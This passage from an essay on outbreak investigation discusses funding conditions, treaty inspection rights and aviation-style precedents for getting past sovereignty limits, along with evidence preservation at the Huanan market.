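He suggests using funding contracts to get around the problem of sovereignty. In countries without comprehensive rules of their own, the United States would fund a laboratory only if it adopted an international standard for managing biological risks. The standard requires records that an outside auditor can check and that investigators could later request. This would improve the records, but a funder cannot always get them. In 2021 NIH asked for notebooks from work it had funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.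 It never received them, and the main penalty available was to cut off the institute's American funding.

Governments have accepted limits on sovereignty in other fields, which weakens it as an objection to an independent investigator. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, although no member has ever done so. In aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, but the countries where it was built and registered have a right to send representatives who can see the evidence. A treaty on outbreaks could give the same right to countries where people had died. The host would keep control of the investigation, but foreign experts would not need its invitation to copy data.

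Agreed rules on preserving evidence might achieve more than a right of entry. No foreign team could have reached the Huanan market before officials closed it, so the people who cleared the stalls would have needed advance written instructions to take samples first.
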